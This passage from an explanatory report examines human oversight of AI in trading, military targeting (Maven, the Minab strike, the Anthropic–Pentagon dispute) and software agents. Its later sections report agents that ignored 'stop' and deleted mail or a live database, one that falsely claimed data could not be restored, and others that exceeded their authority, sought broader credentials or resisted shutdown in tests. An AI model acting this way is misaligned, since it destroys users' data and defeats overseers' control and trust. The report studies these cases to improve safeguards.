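Breeden is mainly concerned that many agents could react to the same event in the same way and worsen a fall in prices. Stops at individual firms are poorly suited to this, because every firm could stay within its own limits while all of them sell together. If they all used their kill functionality at once, they would also withdraw their offers to buy when sellers needed them. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's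 design encourage this herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch for faulty AI models. Using it would require someone to identify the faulty models during a crash, whereas an exchange can halt all trading in a share without knowing who is responsible.

Specialists disagree about how much AI adds to the risks of ordinary algorithmic trading. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members of an expert group advising the Bank doubted that it added much, while others pointed out that AI systems do not always respond to the same situation in the same way. The present rules depend on tests, which this inconsistency would make less informative. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added in November that trading agents could collude, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI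 trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

Even so, trading has advantages that other uses of AI lack. An order to an exchange has to pass through a few known gateways where someone else can block it, however the firm's software made the decision. Robodebt had no outside organisation checking each demand before it went out. People can halt a software agent at several points, but if it works through files, browsers and accounts, there may be no single gateway that all its actions must pass through. EU firms must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm, trader or client behind it. A mistaken trade can sometimes be cancelled, and a firm can usually sell what it bought by accident, even if at a loss, whereas nobody can undo a road death or a cancer found too late.

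Like trades, payments pass through central systems and leave records, but people depend on them continuously. Members of the Bank's expert group worried that a kill switch for a faulty AI system could also block payments across the financial system. Investors can usually wait 15 minutes for a share market to reopen, but a halt in payments could leave people unable to buy food or employers unable to pay wages.

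## Military targeting: human approval at speed and the supplier's power to refuse

Several people may check a military target before a strike, but unlike the broker and the exchange that handle a share order, they all answer to the same chain of command. Outsiders, including the companies that supply the software, rarely learn of the decision until after the strike. In 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, fought the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, over limits on how the military may use Anthropic's Claude models.

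### From sensor data to a strike

The US military uses the Maven Smart System to find targets and plan attacks on them. It grew out of a project that the Pentagon began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage, and Palantir, an American software company, supplies it. In simplified form, the work runs like this:

| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one map | Decide where to point the sensors |
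| Identify objects | Marks possible military sites and vehicles | Confirm what each one is and who uses it |
| Choose targets | Proposes targets and ranks them | Check them against intelligence files, lists of protected sites and the law of war |
| Match weapons | Suggests an aircraft or missile for each target | Estimate the harm to civilians and settle the plan |
| Approve | Passes the plan on for a decision | A commander approves or rejects it |
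| Strike and assess | Helps compare images from before and after | Crews launch the weapon, and analysts judge the result |

Maven therefore uses AI at every stage of automation except carrying out the action. The commander is in the loop, but a mistake in any earlier step can appear to the commander as an established fact.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a targeting officer could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At that rate, the average time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. Whether this is dangerous depends on whether officers used to spend the extra time examining the target or copying coordinates between programs.

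### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

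Developers must test an autonomous weapon under realistic conditions. It must stay within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off the attack or request input from an operator. Its controls must show what it is doing and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Exempt weapons include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack.

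The word "appropriate" leaves open how much judgment is enough, who must exercise it and when. In 2018 the United States told other governments that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that human judgment does not require manual control. A commander could therefore comply by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive sets no minimum review time and doesn't list what the reviewer must know.

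The directive also barely covers the steps where Maven is used. Under its definition, a cruise missile that flies to coordinates a person approved is not an autonomous weapon, even if software proposed the coordinates. The directive's special reviews would therefore not apply, though the law of war still requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military.

The text of Directive 3000.09 still appears to be the January 2023 version, but the Department's policy on contracts changed in 2026. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the Department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Under the clause, only the law limits what the military may do with a supplier's AI. The directive is the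 Department's own policy, so the Department can loosen it without asking Congress or the supplier.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

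The fullest account of the cause comes from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who spoke to Bloomberg. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relays the main findings from American press reports. US intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. American analysts recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, adds that the Bloomberg investigation also blamed staffing cuts.

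These explanations are compatible. The old classification was the original error, the disconnected systems kept the correction from the people planning strikes, and trust in Maven may explain why nobody rechecked it. The AI's contribution is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, but a simple list drawn from the same database would also have included it.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), it also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Even if that is true, the staff may have relied too much on Maven by counting on a check it was never built to make. In that case the Department is most responsible, because it decided how its staff would use the system and who would verify the targets. Palantir would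 share the blame if it had let the Department believe that Maven checked the age of the data, but nothing public shows that it did.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If so, the officer had the authority to refuse the target and perhaps the time to examine it, but the file may have described a military site. If it did, putting most of the blame on the officer would be unfair under the conditions Crootof and colleagues set for holding a person in the loop responsible. It would be fairer if the officer could easily have checked recent images and didn't.

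At the campaign's pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours, a single officer approving them in turn would have had 86 seconds for each, but the military has many officers to share the work. If a careful check, with recent images and a search of other databases, takes 30 minutes, a thousand checks take 500 hours. That is a day's work for 63 people on eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could manage.

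The calculation cannot show how long anyone spent reviewing the school. Planners probably prepared many of the opening day's targets well in advance, so the pace of the strikes may have little to do with the pace of the reviews. More time would not have helped a reviewer who only reread the outdated file, because that reviewer needed a new photograph or the note from 2019. Newer Tomahawks can change course in flight, but only if someone discovers the mistake in time.

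The public has learned very little from the official inquiry. It began in March and investigators interviewed service members, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding the results. 凤凰网 reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, yet by late September the government had still not said so publicly. The results were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek. Robodebt's victims waited years for an inquiry, but it questioned ministers in public, whereas the Pentagon can withhold its findings from the families waiting in Minab.

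Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision on a strike. He also said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. By then, Anthropic had spent months in court with the Pentagon over how its models could be used.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides began negotiating over a new internal platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

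Amodei told the Department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would offer little protection.

Hegseth objected that a company should not hold "veto power" over the military. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the military needed it.

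Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March he formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The Department chose to keep relying on Claude for months after the ban, even though it had called the supplier a threat to national security. Trump allowed up to six months for the change, and the Department's chief information officer told staff to remove the products within 180 days. The war with Iran began the day after the ban. As the deployer, the Department had the authority and the capacity to give up Claude, but an abrupt halt could have disrupted work that depended on it.

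### Whether the supplier could switch Claude off

Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department, set out the government's case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the Department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, based on media reports in the court file. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection.

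In the California case, the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence about the technology. According to that evidence, once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Department's systems, it cannot enter, alter or shut down the model, or see what users ask. The version for national security customers records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them and the monitoring cannot interfere with the model. A deployed model does not change by itself. Anthropic must train a new one to update it, and the Department and outside cloud companies test the new model before anyone uses it. *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the government eventually conceded that Anthropic had no backdoor.

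Anthropic therefore claimed a narrow stop authority over the two forbidden uses but lacked the stop capacity to enforce it. It could object if it learned of a breach, and it could decline to supply the next model, but it could not detect a breach or halt the model.

Anthropic also has influence through training, because it trains each new model to refuse certain tasks. The appeals court in Washington relied on this in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), where the majority said that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The California court had found one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, much less alarming. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

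Refusals are still a concern for a military customer because tests can miss a situation in which a model will refuse, and the customer may discover it in the middle of an operation. But any supplier's model can fail in an untested situation, even if the supplier has agreed to all lawful uses. Testing addresses that risk more directly than a contract clause does.

### Two rulings on the same label

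Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The cases concerned the same events but different laws.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
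| Anthropic's control over Claude | None once the model is deployed | It shapes each new version through training |
| Reason for the label | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Result | Label set aside | Label upheld |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The government's conduct counted heavily against it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal label, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin also said the Department was free to choose another supplier, which made the wider punishment harder to justify.

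The Washington majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that under the 2018 law a supplier's conduct can make it a risk whatever its motives. Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the Department cannot use AI "trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, and Anthropic will decide how those behave. Judge Gregory Katsas had already pressed the company on future models at the May hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

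Dependence on future versions is a weakness for the military, but it would take effect slowly. If a new model refused too much, the Department could keep using the old one while it looked for a replacement. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". That is a different danger, and the California evidence gives little reason to think Anthropic could deliberately cause it in a model already in use.

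Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" does not cover an honest contract restriction. The word appears in the law beside others such as "sabotage", so she read it as limited to deliberate, deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. The trade group CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), also objects that the ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

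The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. The label under the 2018 law remains in force and keeps Claude out of the Department's supply chain. Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the order against all business between Anthropic and military contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in the second half of November. Morse expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

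### Should a supplier be able to say no?

The best argument against a supplier's veto is that voters can remove a president but not the executives of an AI company. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Amodei said in February that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Commanders also have to know before an operation begins that their tools will work. Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

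A supplier is also badly placed to judge a particular strike. Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, and Amodei did not know whether Claude had any role in Minab. Michael said company leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a forbidden use. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. If Anthropic had insisted on such calls, it would have taken part in the decision with less information than anyone else involved, while a military unit waited for an answer.

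A limit agreed in advance avoids most of these problems because the customer knows about it before signing, can plan around it and can buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The maker of a model may also know better than its users where the model fails. It has good reason to refuse a use for which it considers the model unsafe, and refusing does not put it in command of military operations.

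The comparison is weaker for surveillance, where Anthropic's objection was partly moral and political. Supporters of a supplier's veto can answer that the law may take years to catch up and that someone should refuse in the meantime. Opponents can ask why a company should be the one to refuse, and what happens when the next company refuses something that most voters want. A refusal could decide national policy if only one supplier had a capable model, but when several compete, the supplier mostly just loses a customer.

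The Department could have replaced Anthropic without calling it a security risk. The legal blog Notice & Comment points out that the Department did not use the ordinary procurement channels for winding down the relationship. The Washington majority answered that contractors had built Claude into their own products, so the Secretary was allowed to break with Anthropic completely instead of investigating every use. That is a better reason for removing Claude from military systems than for treating an openly stated contract term as manipulation.

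If a person approved the target, as Petraeus believes, neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare gives the supplier no say over a strike that a human has authorised on bad information. Preventing such a strike depends on the military's own checks.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said after the talks that "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that China, in its account of them, called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released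 after the talks.

The two countries put a narrower statement in writing in November 2024, when the official accounts of a meeting between President Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement specifies the decision and the weapon. Bessent's version is much broader but leaves "involved" undefined, so it could describe a commander who approves each target or one who only switches the system on. Neither government published a way to check what the other's forces do.

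## Software agents: approving, interrupting and undoing

A developer who supervises a software agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of small actions a day, nearly all harmless, while trying to do other work, whereas an officer who approves a strike decides about one target. Much of the evidence on how people cope with this comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The company can see how customers use the product, but also has a commercial interest in letting the agent work without interruption.

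### From a request to a deleted branch

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "clean up old branches". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from the company's own log of agent mistakes. A branch is a separate line of changes to a project's code. Some branches exist only on the developer's computer, and others are on a server that colleagues share. The task might run like this:

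1. The model reads the request and proposes a command that lists the branches on the shared server.
2. A program on the developer's computer receives the command as text, checks its permission rules and, if they require it, asks the developer.
3. The program runs the command with the developer's credentials.
4. The server accepts the credentials and returns the list, which the program passes to the model.
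5. The model picks out branches that look old and proposes deleting them. The program sends that command too, and the server deletes them.

The model only produces text, the program holds the credentials, and the server makes the change. If the agent uses the developer's account, the server can't distinguish commands the agent chose from commands the developer chose. The agent may delete branches on the server when the developer wanted to remove only those on their own computer, even though no part of the system has malfunctioned.

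The agent automates all four stages of the work, from gathering information to carrying out the action. The developer is left to supervise, and how much they can supervise depends on the arrangement chosen.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

| Arrangement | What the person does | What can slip through | Who can fairly answer for a wrong deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Reads each command before it runs | A dangerous command among many routine ones | The user, if requests are few and clear; otherwise whoever decided to send so many |
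| Approve the plan | Reads a description of the work before it starts | Anything the plan left vague or omitted | The user for what the plan stated; the provider if the agent departed from it |
| Approve only irreversible actions | Reads the few commands that a rule selects | Commands that the rule wrongly treats as reversible | Whoever wrote the rule, for what it let through; the user for what they approved |
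| Watch and interrupt | Follows the work and stops it when necessary | Any harm that happens faster than the person can react | The deployer that let the agent run; the user only if they could have stopped it in time |

The person is in the loop in the first three arrangements and on the loop in the fourth. In the branch deletion example, a developer who approved every action would at least see the command that named the shared server. A plan to "delete old branches" would be as ambiguous as the original request, so approving it would not resolve the ambiguity. A developer who was only watching would probably learn about the deletion after it had happened.

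Requiring approval only for irreversible actions looks like the best compromise because they are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and reports that only 0.8% were classified as irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask for approval about eight times in 1,000 actions. But Claude classified the actions with a limited view of the customers' systems, and any irreversible action that a rule misclassifies as reversible goes ahead without review.

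People may also disagree about which actions need review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model rate 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer rated 45 of them safe to run without review, and the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. Human reviewers might differ more or less than these simulated ones, but a company still has to choose whose view of risk the rule should follow.

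### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic found that people who have used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

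Anthropic takes this to mean that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since someone who approves every command has little need to interrupt. But the figures do not show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent any harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

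Claude Code also stops on its own for clarification. On harder tasks, it does this more often than people interrupt it, and its rate of stopping more than doubles from the simplest tasks to the most complex. The most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), while only 11% of its stops are to get approval before acting. These pauses are useful but least likely when the agent has confidently misread the request, as with the branches.

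Agents get harder to watch as they work for longer. A typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's staff can no longer read everything their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents there were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading all the output would take even non-technical employees half their week, so the company has the same shortage of reviewing time as the insurer with five claims reviewers.

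### Why Anthropic stopped asking by default

Claude Code used to start in manual mode. In that mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) later put the figure at 97%.

Users accepted 97% of requests, but most were probably for safe, routine commands, so the rate does not prove that people were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Their settings are better evidence of impatience. At some point 62% of users had turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of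 interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic then tested how well people review these requests. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

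The testers refused only six commands that the automatic check would have allowed, so using both together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the automatic check alone. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer looking after a company's customer database might be more careful. Even so, manual approval would have to work several times better in real use to match the automatic check.

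The automatic check, called auto mode, uses a second AI model to review actions in place of the user. It skips low-risk actions such as reading files and editing them inside the project. For other actions, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot mislead it. When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August, and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps.

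The second model also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's early tests, it let through about nine (17%) of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. An instruction to "clean up" can therefore cause errors by both the agent and its reviewer. The company conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

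Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The change of default also shifts responsibility from the user towards the provider. Under manual approval, the provider can point to a record that the user clicked "approve", even if it was the two-hundredth request of the day, which could easily make the user a moral crumple zone. In auto mode, Anthropic supplies the agent, the reviewer and the reviewer's default rules. It is much harder for the company to blame a user who never saw the command, although a user or administrator who loosens the rules takes back some of the responsibility.

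### When more requests make oversight worse

Asking a person about more actions seems as if it could only make an agent safer. Turan shows how it could do the opposite. In a simulation, a reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches the reviewer's capacity, and then becomes less reliable with each further request:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

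where n is the number of requests so far and C is the capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. If the system asks about all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If it asks about the riskiest 64% and lets the rest run, 42% do. The second figure is still terrible, partly because Turan chose hard cases, but asking less often made the system safer.

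An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many routine ones. In the simulation, after 50 routine actions, a system that asked about 88% of routine actions let the harmful one through 40% of the time, while one that asked about 26% caught it every time.

These results follow from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, not from observing people. Some real evidence comes from Anthropic's testers, who refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, the refusal rate fell with more requests, as in the simulation, and it started far below the simulated reviewer's perfect rate.

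By the testers' figures, even a crude filter could stop more dangerous commands than asking a reviewer to approve everything. If the filter showed a fresh reviewer only one in three of the dangerous commands and let the others run, the reviewer would stop 17% of that third, or nearly 6% of the total. That is slightly more than a tired reviewer stops when shown them all. Asking less often can therefore make a reviewer more useful, but both results are dismal, because even a fresh reviewer misses five in six of the dangerous commands they see.

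### Whether supervising agents wears down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents causes both fatigue and a loss of skill. Fatigue goes away after a rest, but the loss of skill lasts longer. The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare moment when the machine fails.

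They argue that the problem is unusually bad with agents, because the same person has to get the work done and check how the agent does it, while the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also stop doing the work that taught them to recognize mistakes, and beginners may never learn to recognize them. If developers then train new models on users' approvals, they may reward agents for output that is easy to approve, which would weaken the next round of supervision.

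Their remedies go beyond a better approval button. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's. Employers could plant known errors to see whether anyone catches them, rotate staff, and have people regularly do the task without AI. They could also avoid assigning reviews to people who benefit when the output passes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking how well people review is itself a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge performance.

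One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as it works. This difference will make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Their paper presents no new measurements, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, early studies of chatbots, and developers' own accounts of finding the work numbing.

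Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) gives their worry some support. In its trial, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make decisions with two reasonable options, such as whether to measure harvests per hectare or per dollar spent. Without telling them, the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure should have been close to 50%.

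The trial weakens the idea that a person who approves a plan has made the important choices in it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reports that about half of the analysts surveyed afterwards rated the final recommendation as more their own ideas than the AI's. Someone in that position may defend a decision in good faith without realising how much of it came from the agent. Following the agent was not a mistake, because both options were defensible, and the trial did not measure whether anyone's skills declined.

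Anthropic found, however, that in everyday use by its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is some evidence that stepping in less often did not mean supervising badly.

These figures do not rule out the problem that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The agent may have improved over those months, which could raise the success rate even if its supervisors were getting worse. Counting the code changes that a company later reverses would not rule it out either. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change, so the reversal rate could stay steady for a while even if the team was getting worse at spotting faults. Neither measure shows how well people could work without the agent.

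Anthropic's experience therefore suggests that people can step in less often without worse results in the short run, at least at the company that builds the agent. It is weak evidence about whether they will still review well in five years. Stepping in less often is also relatively safe in software, because teams routinely test changes and can usually reverse them. But an agent with access to live data may do damage that its supervisor can't undo.

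### Two agents that deleted live data

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her real email account. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In the real inbox, which was much larger, the agent began deleting mail. The instruction to wait seems to have been lost when the software condensed the messages to fit the model's working memory.

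Yue told the agent to stop, but it carried on. She could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it, "like I was defusing a bomb". She had the authority to stop it throughout, but could do so only from that computer. At a hypothetical rate of three messages a second, an agent would delete 180 messages during a one-minute run to the computer.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had given the agent the power to delete, with only a sentence of instructions to restrain it. But the agent's design also deserves blame, because it let the most important instruction disappear and left her unable to stop the agent from her phone. The case only partly fits the moral crumple zone, since Yue chose the set-up herself and accepted the blame willingly.

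The other case, which Mitchell and colleagues cite, happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It could do this because it worked directly on the live data and the ban on changes was again only an instruction.

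The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the rollback function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones. Replit was right to take responsibility, because it had supplied both the agent and the environment in which one wrong command could reach live data.

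Agents exceed their instructions often enough that neither case looks like a rare accident. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents acting outside the authority users had given them in 19.2% of several thousand test runs. The rate may be lower in everyday tasks. Some models have also worked around attempts to shut them down in tests, and Perez regards this capacity to resist as the main difference between agents and older machines. Typing "stop" into a chat window works only if the agent obeys, so it should never be the only way to halt one.

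### Stops placed before the harm

When a deletion takes a fraction of a second, it is almost impossible for a supervisor to stop it in time. The alternative is to prevent the agent from doing damage or to make sure that someone can repair it. Four measures do this without relying on a person to watch the screen.

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do with its credentials. Yue's agent needed only to read messages and write suggestions. If its access had excluded deletion, the mail service would have blocked the delete command, however badly the agent had misread its instructions. The system that makes the change then enforces the limit, as a stock exchange does when it rejects an order.

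The drawback of narrow permissions is that someone has to grant each new one as the work requires it, and people in a hurry tend to grant too much. Agents can also grant too much. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing records, chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The automatic check blocked it. In another case from the company's log, an agent whose login failed began searching the computer for other credentials, so narrow permissions protect little if the agent can reach broader ones.

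Delaying an agent's action gives the owner more time to notice a mistake before it does harm. An email agent could move messages to a folder that empties after a week, and a company could make its server keep deleted branches for 30 days. Delays work well for deletions because people rarely need something deleted immediately, but they work poorly for urgent tasks such as repairing a failed website.

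Backups limit how much a mistake can destroy. If a company copies its database every six hours, it can lose at most six hours of records, provided the copies work. The credentials the agent uses to change the database must not also let it delete the copies, or one wrong command could remove both. Somebody also has to practise restoring the copies, since an untested backup may turn out to be incomplete when it is needed.

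Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. Programmers rely on it constantly, which is one reason why auto mode lets Claude edit a project's files without review. Rollback can also provide the safe state after an interruption. If someone halts an agent halfway through reorganising a database, half the records may be in the old format and half in the new, and returning to the version from before the agent started is often safer than letting it finish. But rollback also removes any good changes made in the meantime, such as new customer orders.

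Backups and rollbacks can't undo the leak of a password or recall a message that someone has read, so such actions have to be checked beforehand. Auto mode is therefore meant never to approve sending secrets or private code outside the company. A user who still wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which also makes it clear who decided.

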